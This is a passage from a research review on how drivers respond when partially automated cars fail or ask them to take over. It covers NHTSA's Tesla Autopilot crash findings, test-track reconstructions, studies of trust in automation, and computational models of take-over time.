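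One of the 16 crashes closely resembles the Gothenburg experiment. In January 2018 a Tesla in Culver City, California, was following another vehicle at about 21 mph when that vehicle changed lanes, revealing a parked fire engine. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents independently of NHTSA, found that the lead vehicle moved away 3 to 4 seconds before the crash. With nothing left to follow, the Tesla accelerated towards its set speed. It warned the driver about half a second before impact and hit the fire engine at about 31 mph. The NTSB attributed the crash to the driver's inattention and overreliance, and to a design that let him disengage from driving. In similar crashes in 2024, two Fords using the hands-free BlueCruise system hit stationary vehicles at night, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, and people died in both.

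### How long the hazard was in view

NHTSA widened its review to 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly on. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the document that closed the investigation, sets aside 489 for reasons such as insufficient data or another driver being at fault. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver had time to avoid or at least hit more slowly. At least 13 crashes in the investigation were fatal.

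Investigators could estimate how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of the frontal crashes. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives the distribution:

| Hazard visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

The 42 crashes in the third row resemble the test-track cut-out, where drivers had about 3 seconds after the lead car swerved. The 59 in the first two rows are harder to explain by expectation alone. A driver who expects the car to brake should start to worry once it passes the point where it normally brakes, and with 10 seconds available, that leaves time to act. Many of these drivers were probably not watching the road, but the crash data seldom record where they were looking.

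In 135 incidents the logs also recorded what the driver did. The driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all in 82% of them, and steered that late or not at all in 78%. These figures cover only crashes, so they do not measure how often Autopilot users respond too late. A driver who brakes 4 seconds before reaching a parked lorry usually avoids it and is not counted, so crash data contain mostly late responses, whether the car was automated or driven manually. To show that automation delayed drivers' responses, NHTSA would need the same figures for comparable crashes in manual driving, which its analysis does not include.

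### Drivers who cancelled the steering without knowing it

Another 111 of the 467 crashes began when the driver pulled on the steering wheel. On Autopilot, a firm enough pull cancelled the automated steering but left the cruise control running, so the car kept its speed and drifted out of its lane. NHTSA examined 55 of these cases in detail and judged that the driver had probably switched off the steering by accident or without noticing. In 43 of them, the car crashed within 5 seconds.

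These drivers apparently believed that the car was still steering, and this mode confusion ended in crashes. The design also made it risky to steer alongside Autopilot, which resisted small corrections at the wheel and then switched off if the driver steered harder. The other manufacturers' systems that NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed lane-centring, which keeps the driver partly in the control loop. In the remaining 145 crashes, the car lost its grip on wet or otherwise slippery roads, so they provide little evidence of how drivers respond.

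### The recall and what followed

Tesla agreed in December 2023 to recall all 2,031,220 US cars with Autopilot, acknowledging that the system's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. The remedy was a software update with more prominent warnings and stricter conditions of use. NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 and on the same day opened another into whether the remedy worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes of cars that already had the update, and notes that owners had to opt in to part of the update and could easily reverse that part. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that in NHTSA's tests with the cabin camera covered, the update did not change how the attention warnings started.

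According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), 2,007,492 of the cars, almost 99%, had the update by January 2026. This figure does not measure whether drivers now pay more attention.

NHTSA has since investigated the driver-assistance system that Tesla sells as Full Self-Driving (Supervised). In spring 2026 it upgraded an investigation, covering 3.2 million cars, that began with crashes in which the system failed to alert drivers to take control in fog and other poor visibility (Condon, 2026, *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*). The suspected defect is the missing warning. Drivers in fog may also assume that the system would warn them if it could not see.

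### Crashes with no warning, or one that came too late

*Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes two crashes in China with timelines detailed enough to follow second by second. Each car was using a Level 2 function that follows the navigation route as well as the lane.

In October 2022, after dark, one of the cars left the motorway for a curved exit ramp at 111 km/h without slowing down. Its steering assistance switched off 2.4 seconds before the crash and the rest of the system 0.65 seconds later, as the car began to leave its lane. The car gave no warning. The driver reacted quickly, braking and steering about a second after the car started to drift and 0.75 seconds before the crash, but the car still hit the guardrail at 87 km/h.

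The December 2022 crash took place on a straight, lit expressway with roadworks ahead, marked by cones, signs and a works vehicle with its tail lights on. The car was 250 metres away 10 seconds before impact and 62 metres away at 3.7 seconds. The driver first acted about 1.5 seconds before impact, when the car was 7 metres away according to the log. These last two figures are hard to reconcile, because the car had been travelling at roughly 25 metres a second. The car again gave no warning.

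In a third crash, the car did warn the driver. On 29 March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7 with its driver assistance on approached a closed section of motorway in Anhui province at 116 km/h. According to Xiaomi's published log, which gives times to the nearest second, the car warned of an obstacle and began to slow down. One second later the driver had taken over and was braking and steering. The car hit a concrete barrier between 2 and 4 seconds after the warning, and three people died. The driver reacted faster than the 2.72-second average in the take-over studies. At 116 km/h, a car needs about 97 metres to stop, assuming a one-second reaction and firm emergency braking of 8 m/s². It covers that distance in about 3 seconds if it doesn't slow down.

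All times in this table are seconds before impact:

| Crash | Problem apparent | Warning | Driver's first input | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 Tesla crashes into emergency and maintenance vehicles | 8 on average | Just before impact, in most | None between 5 and 2 | No request |
| Culver City, 2018 | 3 to 4 | 0.5 | None | No request, and a collision warning too late to use |
| Exit ramp, China, 2022 | 2.4 (steering off) | None | 0.75 | No request |
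| Roadworks, China, 2022 | Probably 10 or more | None | About 1.5 | No request |
| Xiaomi SU7, 2025 | Unknown | 2 to 4 | 1 to 3 | Driver answered a warning that came too late |

None of them shows a driver who had adequate time after a take-over request and failed to answer it. All involved supervised systems.

### Recreating the crashes on a closed track

Li and colleagues used the two 2022 crashes to design tests for two production Level 2 cars at a proving ground near Chengdu. They ran each scenario three times with experienced drivers at the wheel. Neither car issued a take-over request in any test, although both sometimes gave collision or lane-departure warnings.

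Both cars left the lane when they entered a curve with a 250-metre radius at 120 km/h. The lane-departure warnings came between 0.42 and 0.79 seconds before the car crossed the line, and lane-keeping switched off at the same moment. A driver who relied on the warning would have had to take the wheel faster than the average driver in any of the take-over experiments.

With stationary obstacles at 60 km/h, the results were erratic:

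| Obstacle | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary car | Stopped | Did not detect it |
| Stationary car with a pedestrian behind it | Stopped | Stopped |
| Overturned car | Did not detect it | Did not detect it |
| Traffic cone or cardboard box | Did not detect it | Did not detect it |

Car B stopped for a stationary car with a person behind it, but not for a stationary car alone. An owner who had seen it stop once would reasonably expect it to stop again, and could not have predicted the difference from any sensible rule about stationary cars. For a pedestrian standing in the lane, car A sounded a warning 2.0 to 2.3 seconds before it would have hit the dummy, but did not brake. A driver who was used to car A stopping for other cars could take that warning to mean that it was handling the situation.

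Li and colleagues conclude that a driver needs at least 4.12 seconds to take over safely when there is an obstacle ahead. They added the 2.72-second average from the simulator literature to 1.40 seconds, the average time before collision at which their test drivers stepped in. The total is weaker evidence than it looks because those drivers were alert, knew what was coming and had been told to wait until a collision was 2 seconds away. The 1.40 seconds therefore reflects the test protocol as much as human ability.

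### Missing miles and interested witnesses

Researchers cannot judge a system's risk from crash counts without knowing how far people drove with it, and the counts are incomplete. Tesla mostly learns of a crash when an airbag or a similar device fires, and NHTSA found that airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that US police record. Most other manufacturers wait for customers to report a crash, so a company that collects data automatically can look worse because it learns of more crashes. NHTSA therefore based its finding on the circumstances of the crashes, such as how long the hazard was in view, rather than on crash rates.

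Drivers' accounts need checking against the car's records. In June 2026 a Tesla left a residential street in Katy, Texas, at more than 70 mph and killed a woman in her home. The driver told police the self-driving software was on. The NTSB concluded that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator to the floor, Condon reports. He may have been sincere, since people can press the wrong pedal and believe they are braking, but an investigator with only his statement would have blamed the automation.

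Drivers have reason to worry about blame. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, gave 250 people a short story in which a car suddenly asks its driver to take over, the driver fails and the car crashes. Readers held the driver mostly responsible, even when the story said that she had been watching the road throughout. They recognised that a distracted driver was less able to avoid the crash, but they did not blame her less or shift any blame to the manufacturer. A driver who expects this judgement has a reason to say that the car was in control and that she was watching. Manufacturers also have an interest in how crashes are described, and where NHTSA lacked video or logs for the later crashes, it worked from Tesla's own narratives.

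The driver's expectations are the hardest thing to establish after a crash. NHTSA concluded that there was a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do, but its evidence was mostly indirect: the product's name, how readily the system could take over the driving, and how late people acted. In Gothenburg, the researchers could ask drivers minutes after the impact what they had been thinking, and they had video of the drivers' faces. A crash log includes no interview or video, so a driver who was daydreaming and one who watched the lorry get closer while waiting for the car to brake would leave the same record of a hand on the wheel and an untouched brake pedal.

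## How trust is measured, and whether it causes poor take-overs

Researchers can learn what a driver believes about her car by asking her or by inferring it from her behaviour, and the two methods often disagree. Any explanation that blames late responses on overtrust therefore depends on how trust was measured. In the Gothenburg study, for example, only high-trust drivers crashed, but they rated their trust afterwards.

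### Asking drivers

Most studies measure trust with a questionnaire. A popular one, which Jian and colleagues published in 2000, has 12 items that drivers score from 1 to 7. Some ask whether the system is dependable or reliable, and others whether it is deceptive or underhanded. In *Exploring How Physio-Psychological States Affect Drivers' Takeover Performance in Conditional Automated Vehicles*, Wang, Wang and colleagues gave it to 42 drivers and checked how closely each item followed the others. "Dependable" and "reliable" followed the others most closely, and "familiar" did so poorly on this check that they left it out.

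Other questionnaires mix several beliefs. Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes*, asked 50 people whether they would feel safe in an automated vehicle, whether they would let it drive when they were bored or tired, and whether they trusted themselves to take back control. Before the first drive, 90% agreed at least slightly that they could take back control, but they were split on whether an automated car could manage complex situations. An average over all the items would hide that difference. Worryingly, 40% agreed that they would hand over the driving in fog, glare or rain, which can blind a car's sensors.

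Trust can change faster than people can fill in a questionnaire, so some researchers ask a single question repeatedly. In *Building Trust Profiles in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Avetisyan, Ayoub and colleagues (2023) asked 70 students "How much do you trust the AV?" every 25 seconds, on a scale from 0 to 10. Each student answered about 70 times over two drives of about 15 minutes. This method picks up rises and falls that a questionnaire at the end would miss. But the repeated question also reminds people that the car may not deserve their trust, which could make them more watchful than an owner commuting to work.

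Interviews, like those in Gothenburg, let drivers explain what they expected, but the answers depend on drivers' memory and their willingness to admit mistakes.

### Inferring trust from behaviour

Researchers also infer trust from where drivers look, where they keep their hands and whether they leave the automation on. *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues, 2021) cites an experiment by Hergeth and colleagues in which drivers who reported more trust checked the road less often while busy with another task. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), a simulator study, also found that higher trust went with less attention to monitoring.

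Gaze is still a poor substitute for a trust rating, because people look away from the road for many reasons, such as interest in a film. Looking away is also a form of reliance, which is distinct from trust. A researcher who measures trust by how little a driver watches the road has assumed that trust makes people look away, and so cannot test whether it does.

Hand position has similar problems as a measure of trust. Yu and colleagues found that drivers who reported low trust held the top of the steering wheel, while those who reported high trust rested a hand near the bottom. In *Dissociation of subjective and objective measures of trust in vehicle automation*, Petkac, Sato and colleagues applied this idea to 25 drivers who went through eight near-collisions in a simulator. The car behaved the same for everyone, but the researchers described it to some drivers as Level 2 and to others as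 Level 3. Around the time of the collision alert, the Level 2 group had their hands higher, scoring 3.60 on a five-point scale against 2.45 for the Level 3 group. Two trust questionnaires showed no significant difference between the groups.

Petkac and colleagues suggest that behaviour may capture something that questionnaires miss. A simpler explanation is that the hand scores mostly reflect compliance, because the researchers had told the Level 2 group to keep their hands on the wheel and the Level 3 group only to be ready to take over. Petkac and colleagues accept that this could explain part of the gap. Within the groups, hand position was almost unrelated to the questionnaire answers. The one significant correlation was the opposite of what one would expect, since Level 3 drivers who reported less distrust held their hands higher.

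### When ratings and choices diverge

Ayoub and colleagues measured both the stated trust and the choices of 42 students, who watched videos of a simulated Level 3 car approaching hazards such as a broken-down truck. Half first saw ten videos in which the car handled every hazard, and the other half saw ten in which it failed every time. All then watched 20 more, in which the car failed one, four or six times. They repeated the session on other days until they had seen all three failure rates.

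Each video paused for 9 seconds before the car acted, and the student said whether she would like to take over. After seeing the outcome, she could change her mind. Then she scored six statements about the car, such as "I trust the automation in this situation", from 1 to 7.

The ratings adapted quickly. Students who had just seen ten failures gave the car an average of 1.6 to 1.8, and for the next video this was already between 3.3 and 3.9. Over the 20 videos, the average rating followed the car's accuracy and did not depend significantly on which videos the student had seen first. The choices showed the opposite pattern. Accuracy made no significant difference to them, but the first ten videos did. Students who had started with ten successes more often made choices that matched how the car then performed, and those who had started with ten failures changed their minds more often. (The paper's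 abstract gives this last result the other way round, but the analysis is clear.)

It would be tempting to conclude that people update what they say about a car sooner than what they do with it. A driver like that might honestly report that she no longer trusted her car and still leave it to brake. But the experiment is weak support for this, for several reasons:

- The students chose before they saw the outcome and gave their ratings after it, so the ratings may simply describe the video they had just watched.
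- The statement that asks directly about trust did depend on the first ten videos. The effect disappeared only in the average of all six statements.
- A choice counted as a match if the student left the car alone and it coped, or took over and it would have failed. Someone who never took over would match in 19, 16 or 14 of the 20 videos, depending on the car's accuracy, and a good guesser could do better without trusting the car at all. Guessing was possible because all the failures happened in bad weather.

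Nobody in this study was in a moving car either. Avetisyan and colleagues came closer, with a desktop simulator in which students played Tetris while a Level 3 car drove. Each student met eight hazards or supposed hazards. One group received a correct take-over request every time. A second group received eight requests, four of which were false alarms. For the third group, the car missed four of the hazards and gave no request for them.

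The researchers then used a clustering algorithm to sort the 70 students into three profiles. It worked from 48 measures, including the running trust ratings, personality, emotions and the group the student was in. The table shows average trust, converted to a scale from 0 to 1:

| Profile | Students | Trust in self-driving cars before the drive | Trust during the drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believers | 31 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
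| Oscillators | 23 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Disbelievers | 16 | 0.42 | 0.45 |

The oscillators started with the most trust, but their ratings rose and fell with each recent event. The believers' trust started out moderate and grew. A questionnaire given only beforehand would therefore have identified the wrong people as the most trusting. Individuals also reacted differently to the same car. Predicting a student's profile from their group was correct 60% of the time, compared with 44% for guessing "believer" for everyone.

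With more of the measures added, a statistical model predicted the profiles with about 90% accuracy. This is partly expected, because the algorithm had built the profiles from those same measures. Avetisyan and colleagues did not examine whether believers took over later than disbelievers, so the profiles describe how trust varies but do not show that it affects safety.

### Does trust delay the response?

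If drivers who report high trust take over later, trust may have slowed them down. But drivers may also base their ratings on how the take-over went, or a trait such as a calm temperament may lead them both to report high trust and to act late. Researchers can keep the outcome from affecting ratings by collecting them before the event. They can rule out temperament by randomly assigning people to a treatment that raises or lowers their trust.

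Correa-Jullian and colleagues' experiment shows how strongly ratings respond to recent events. In each of four simulated drives, the car began to follow the vehicle ahead too closely. In two of the drives, a message told the driver to brake once a collision was less than 5 seconds away, and in the other two no message appeared. Drivers rated the system from 1 to 7 after each drive:

| | With a warning | Without a warning |
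|---|---|---|
| Light traffic | 4.96 | 3.89 |
| Heavy traffic | 4.35 | 3.89 |

The car made the same mistake every time, so the missing warning alone lowered drivers' trust ratings by about a point in light traffic and half a point in heavy traffic. This was reasonable, since a car that warns its driver deserves more trust than one that does not. But it means that a trust rating taken after a take-over is partly a judgement of that take-over.

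Over the whole session, the share of participants who agreed they would feel safe in an automated vehicle fell from 74% to 28%. The share who agreed they would hand over the driving in bad weather fell from 40% to around 10%, even though the car's fault was tailgating. People seem to lose trust in the car as a whole, much as Lee and See describe them gaining it.

Bad outcomes therefore lower trust ratings. A driver who responds late and is frightened should rate the car lower, which would weaken a link between high trust and late responses. The outcome could create such a link only if drivers inferred their trust from not having acted, as some in Gothenburg may have done.

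There is some evidence that temperament affects trust. Kraus, Scholz and colleagues (2020), in *Scared to Trust?*, measured people's personality and anxiety before their first drive in a simulated highly automated car, and their trust after they had driven with it for a while. Anxious people trusted the car less. People with higher self-esteem, or a stronger belief in their own ability to cope, trusted it more, partly because they were less anxious. A self-assured driver might therefore trust the car more and also be slower to take over, without one causing the other. Kraus and colleagues studied only trust, so this explanation would also need evidence that the same traits delay take-overs.

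Körber, Baseler and Bengler (2018) provide the strongest evidence that trust itself matters, because they manipulated it. They gave 40 people either an introduction written to promote trust in a simulated Level 3 car or one written to lower trust in the same car. Everyone then rode for 17 minutes on a motorway and encountered three situations, with another task to do in between. Taking over was optional in the first and last situations, but in the second the driver had to take over to avoid a collision.

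The introductions produced a medium-sized difference in reported trust. Drivers in the trust-promoting group looked less at the road and the instruments and more at their other task. In the critical situation, they took control 1.15 seconds later on average, during which a car at 120 km/h travels 38 metres, and they came 0.93 seconds closer to a collision. Six of them hit the obstacle, and nobody in the other group did. If the two groups were the same size, chance alone would produce a split that uneven in about one in 50 such experiments.

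Because the introduction came first, the outcome cannot explain this difference, and temperament could explain it only if the random assignment produced unbalanced groups. It is less certain that the introduction worked by changing trust. Praising a car also changes what people think it will do and how much they believe they need to watch, and either belief could delay a take-over regardless of how much trust they report. The abstract also says that when taking over was optional, the odds of overruling the car were 3.65 to 5 times as high in the trust-promoting group. This is puzzling because drivers who trust a car should overrule it less, so it may be a wording error.

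A newer simulator experiment, at the Japan Automobile Research Institute, suggests that what drivers are told about automation can change how they take over without changing how much they trust it. Fifty-five drivers who had never used Level 2 automation heard one of three briefings, each about 5 minutes long, which gave minimal instructions, explained how the car senses the road, or concentrated on its limits. After 15 minutes of automated driving, the car ahead braked hard and the system issued a take-over request. The drivers rated their trust from 0 to 100 three times before this event and once after it.

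Average trust rose in all three groups, from 51–59 at the start to 64–72 at the end, and the briefings had no detectable effect on it. They did affect how quickly drivers took over, with a median of 2.1 seconds for those who had learned how the car senses the road and 2.8 seconds for those who had heard about its limits. Since the groups trusted the car about equally, trust is unlikely to explain the gap. Neither group differed significantly from the drivers given minimal instructions, who had a median of 2.7 seconds and included one who took 22.9 seconds.

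Drivers whose trust grew most during the Japanese experiment also reported more mind-wandering, as the overtrust theory predicts. The correlation was weak (0.30, which accounts for about 9% of the variation), and drivers reported their mind-wandering only after the emergency.

Wang and colleagues tried to separate the influences statistically. Each of their 42 drivers took over 21 times in a simulated Level 3 car, always with 10 seconds' notice, before a motorway exit, an accident or a patch of fog. The researchers then fitted a structural equation model, which estimates the strength of links between variables specified in advance. Drivers with more trust took over slightly later but more smoothly, with gentler braking and smaller deviations from their lane.

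Trust has only a small link with the time drivers take to take over and with how smoothly they do it. A driver whose trust was one standard deviation above average took about 0.14 standard deviations longer to take over, which corresponds to roughly 2% of the variation in take-over time. The link between trust and smoothness was weaker, at 0.08, while mental workload had a somewhat stronger link with take-over time, at 0.20. The paper reports the link between trust and take-over time in both its results and its conclusion, but a sentence in its discussion contradicts this.

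The model cannot establish which way the links run, because Wang and colleagues chose the directions. They also asked drivers to rate how they had felt before each take-over only after it had happened. After a dozen requests, few drivers can have been surprised by the next one.

The smoother take-overs do not necessarily contradict the six collisions in Körber, Baseler and Bengler's study. A relaxed driver with 10 seconds' notice and a manageable situation has time to start late, but she may not in an emergency. The harm from trust probably depends on the time budget, but no experiment has yet varied both trust and the time budget with enough drivers to be sure.

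### What owners believe

Experimenters control what participants hear about the car, but owners form their beliefs from advertising, other owners and their own driving. The system's name alone may mislead them. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* (Nordhoff, 2024) cites a survey by Teoh that compared the names of five Level 2 systems on the market. People who saw the name "Autopilot" were the most likely to think it safe to take their hands off the wheel or talk with passengers while the system was on.

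People who have used such a system may be more sceptical. Nordhoff interviewed 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta about when and why the automation switches off or they switch it off. One of the most frequent reasons was that the driver expected it to fail, with 138 mentions, compared with 149 for objects and events that the car could not handle and 75 for bad weather. A program counted key terms that occurred close together, so these are numbers of mentions, not of people. Many of these drivers stepped in before anything had gone wrong, unlike the drivers who crashed in Gothenburg.

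This is weak evidence that owners in general are so cautious. Nordhoff recruited through online Tesla communities, and 91% of the sample were men and 30% were engineers. The Beta software also made frequent mistakes, from phantom braking to running red lights, which would keep drivers alert. Most importantly, drivers who are asked why they switch the automation off can report only the problems they noticed, so their answers leave out any they missed.

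Owners can trust their car without thinking it is flawless. Koskinen, Lyyra and colleagues analysed an online forum where drivers discussed Autopilot, and summarised their analysis on an LSE business blog. The most trusting drivers agreed that the system was imperfect but felt they had learned how it behaved and could prepare for its mistakes. A more cautious group kept using it but felt unable to predict it, and stressed the need to stay alert. Others had stopped using it, at least in some situations, and some regretted buying it.

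Much of the most confident group's trust was therefore trust in themselves. This is safe as long as the car's failures follow a pattern, but some do not. In Li and colleagues' tests, for example, a car stopped for a stationary vehicle only when a pedestrian stood behind it.

Owners may also misjudge how well they supervise the system. Nordhoff cites a study in which Level 2 users did more secondary tasks over time, according to both objective measurements and their own reports. They also reported trusting the system more and focusing more on the road when it was on.

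## Computational models of the driver's response

Computational models use measurable facts about the situation, and often about the driver, to calculate a take-over time, a probability or a whole simulated manoeuvre. Overtrust, poor monitoring and wrong predictions can all explain why a driver acts late, but these explanations don't give a time in seconds. Car makers want numerical predictions because serious failures are rare, and no company can put enough people through near-collisions to find them all.

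*Toward Computational Simulations of Behavior During Automated Driving Takeovers* (McDonald, Alambeigi and colleagues, 2019) reviews the experiments and models of the time and describes how engineers combine them. Engineers start from recordings of the seconds before a dangerous event, simulate the driver and the automation from there, and compare how many crashes each design would produce. A poor driver model would make the comparison unreliable, but the review cites a simulation by Roesener and colleagues that came within 3.5% of the actual number of crashes.

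McDonald and colleagues concluded that drivers respond to automated take-overs much as they do to emergencies in manual driving, but with a delay. If so, engineers can reuse existing models of braking and steering and concentrate on explaining the delay.

### Regression on take-over time

The simplest models are regressions, which estimate how much each feature of a situation adds to take-over time. Gold and colleagues fitted one to 753 take-overs from six simulator experiments. Their model calculated an expected time from five inputs, which *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) lists as the time budget, traffic density, lane, driver's age and number of earlier take-overs. Zhang and colleagues built a similar model from the 129 studies in their meta-analysis, with yes-or-no inputs such as whether the driver was holding something.

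A regression does not model what the driver sees or thinks, so its estimates are reliable only for situations like those in its data. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, cite Gold and colleagues' estimate that each extra second of warning adds 0.2 to 0.3 seconds to take-over time. When Mole and colleagues tested drivers on silent steering failures, each extra second available added about two thirds of a second. The results may differ because a take-over request gives every driver the same signal to start, however long the time budget, whereas a car that drifts more slowly gives its driver more time but weaker signs that anything is wrong. An engineer who applied the first estimate to silent failures would expect drivers to respond much sooner than they do.

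An ordinary regression also predicts the average take-over time, but the slowest drivers matter most. In *Modeling Drivers' Takeover from Conditional Automation*, Dinparastdjadid (2020) used simulator data to estimate the 15th, 50th and 85th percentiles of take-over time separately. The time budget, the visual demands of the driver's other task and the type of event affected fast and slow take-overs differently.

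### Classifiers that learn from many signals

Machine-learning models accept many more inputs and find their own ways of combining them. Pakdamanian, Sheng and colleagues, in *Considering human/machine interactions*, describe a neural network called DeepTake. Its inputs are signals from the driver's body, a survey taken before the drive, data from the vehicle and what else the driver is doing. It has three outputs:

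- **Intention:** whether the driver will respond to the take-over request at all.
- **Time:** whether she will be fast, medium or slow, timed until she presses two buttons on the steering wheel.
- **Quality:** how well she will steer round an obstacle in her lane. A sideways movement of 3.5 to 7 metres counts as high quality. Less than 3.5 metres is low quality because the car is still in the blocked lane, and 7 to 10 metres is medium because it has swerved too far.

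According to Sun and colleagues, DeepTake's accuracy is between 83% and 96%, depending on the output. Pakdamanian and colleagues give 61% to 79% for earlier classifiers of take-over time or quality.

Accuracy can make a model look better than it is when one outcome is rare. In the simulator study by Schnebelen and colleagues, at most 4% of drivers failed to respond to the request, so a program that always predicted a response would have been right at least 96% of the time. DeepTake's developers also used a fairer measure, which does not depend on how common each outcome is. It is harder still to predict the quality of a driver's control from a short record. Sun and colleagues cite a classifier by Du and colleagues that used a 3-second window to predict good or bad control and scored 64% on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

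Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, used machine learning to find out which inputs matter. They put 57 drivers through nine simulated take-overs each, varying the traffic and the memory task, and analysed 466 of the 513. Their model, XGBoost, adds together the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before it.

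They began with stable characteristics such as age and driving experience. Then they added measures of situation awareness, of spare capacity, or of both. Spare capacity is the driver's ability to handle the task minus the demands of the task. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error of each version in seconds:

| What the model predicted | Driver characteristics only | With situation awareness | With spare capacity | With both |
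|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to look at the road | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Time to press the mode button | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Take-over time | 1.31 | 1.23 | 1.15 | 1.12 |

Situation awareness was most useful for predicting the driver's quick first movements, and spare capacity for predicting the deliberate response. This fits the idea that getting ready to take over is close to a reflex. But even the best model's prediction of the take-over time was typically off by 1.12 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels 31 metres.

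This model explains past take-overs better than it predicts new ones, so a car could not use it as it stands. Drivers rated their awareness and capacity after each take-over, and a driver who had struggled may have rated her capacity lower for that reason. Some of the eye-tracking measures, such as how soon the driver first checked the mirrors, also come from the take-over itself.

### Mental steps in a queue

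A cognitive architecture is a general computer model of the mind, to which a researcher adds the knowledge needed for one task. Deng and colleagues used one called QN-ACTR to model take-overs. QN-ACTR treats the mind as a network of stations, such as those for seeing, remembering and moving the hands. Each station has limited capacity, so new work may have to wait in a queue. The driver's knowledge is written as rules that link a condition to an action.

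Suppose a driver is reading on her phone when the take-over request sounds. Her hearing is free, so she registers the chime immediately. She must look away from the text before she can look at the road, and put down the phone before she can take the wheel with that hand. Some of these steps run in parallel, so the slowest chain of steps determines the take-over time. That chain may be an unexpected one, as in McDonald and colleagues' example of a driver who is eating and decides what to do before she has found somewhere to put her food.

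Deng and colleagues' model reproduced the take-over times in six experiments with a typical error of 0.5 seconds, or 9%. This error is probably not comparable with the XGBoost model's 1.12 seconds, because Deng and colleagues appear to have predicted results for whole experimental conditions, which vary less than individual take-overs.

A model of this type suits Level 3 driving, where a signal starts the first step. In a silent failure, nothing joins the queue until the driver notices a problem. The researcher would therefore have to add a rule for noticing, which is what needs explaining.

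### How quickly an obstacle appears to grow

Models of unprompted responses usually start from looming, the rate at which an object's visual angle grows as the driver approaches it. An object of width W at distance d fills an angle of about W/d. If the driver approaches it at speed v and would hit it in t seconds, the distance is v × t, so the angle is about W/(v × t) and looming is about W/(v × t²).

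In the Gothenburg track experiments, the obstacle came into view about 3 seconds before impact, at 70 km/h or 19.4 m/s. For an object 1.8 metres wide, roughly the width of a car, the formula gives:

| Time to collision | Distance | Looming (radians per second) | Looming relative to size (per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 58 m | 0.010 | 0.33 |
| 2 s | 39 m | 0.023 | 0.50 |
| 1 s | 19 m | 0.093 | 1.00 |

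Looming quadruples when the time to collision halves, so most of the growth comes just before impact. A driver who acts when looming reaches 0.025 radians per second starts 1.9 seconds before impact. A driver who expects the car to deal with the obstacle might wait until looming reaches 0.075 radians per second, 1.1 seconds before impact. Moving the car 2 metres sideways at 4 m/s² takes 1.0 seconds, which leaves the first driver 0.9 seconds to spare and the second 0.1 seconds.

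These thresholds are illustrative. The resulting times are close to the median steering times of low-trust and high-trust drivers in Gothenburg, but nobody measured those drivers' thresholds, so the match is not evidence that the drivers used these values.

The last column of the table divides looming by the angle that the object already fills. The width cancels out, and at constant speed the result, called inverse tau, is 1/t. If drivers respond to looming itself, a rubbish bag 0.6 metres wide reaches the threshold of 0.025 only 1.1 seconds before impact, so drivers should hit bags more often than cars. If they respond to inverse tau, the width makes no difference. In the third Gothenburg experiment, drivers hit the bag and the balloon car equally often, 8 times out of 30 each. This fits inverse tau slightly better, although the groups were small and the lead car's swerve also warned the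 drivers.

### Adding up the evidence

A driver who acted the moment looming crossed a threshold would respond to every brief flicker. In evidence-accumulation models, she adds up the evidence over time and acts when the total is large enough. Bianchi Piccinini, Lehtonen and colleagues (2019), in *How Do Drivers Respond to Silent Automation Failures?*, used this equation, which Svärd and colleagues had developed for emergency braking:

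dA/dt = k × ε(t) − m + ν(t)

A is the evidence gathered so far, and the driver brakes when it reaches 1. The prediction error, ε(t), is the inverse tau she sees minus the inverse tau she expected. The gain, k, sets how much evidence each unit of error adds, and m is all other evidence for or against braking. The last term, ν(t), is random noise, which makes the same driver respond sooner on some occasions than on others.

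Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues set the gain and m using five earlier simulator studies, with 132 participants in total, in which a car ahead braked unexpectedly. They used only the first braking event in each study, because only that one was a true surprise. The best fit was a gain of 2.7 with m at zero, which explained 77% of the variation between the average braking times. A very poor fit would have been unlikely with two adjustable numbers and only five averages.

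The equation can be solved by hand for a car approaching a stationary object at constant speed. The simplest case has no noise, m at zero and a driver who expects no looming. If she first sees the object 3 seconds before impact, the evidence she has accumulated by t seconds before impact is k × ln(3/t). With a gain k of 2.7, this reaches 1 when t is 2.1 seconds. By then she has seen the object for 0.9 seconds and still has time to steer.

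### Expecting the car to brake

Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues extended the equation in two ways to explain why drivers brake later when adaptive cruise control fails silently.

In the *looming prediction* model, the driver expects the car to brake. She subtracts the looming she would see if it braked normally, and only the remainder counts as evidence. At first the approach looks much as she expects, so little evidence accumulates. The gain stays at 2.7 because the model assumes she is as alert as a manual driver. The model, which Engström helped develop, puts the expectation account of Engström and colleagues in mathematical form.

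In the *lower gain* model, the driver expects nothing in particular, but supervising the car has made her less alert, so each unit of looming adds less evidence. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues chose a gain of 1.1 because it gave braking times similar to those of the looming prediction model.

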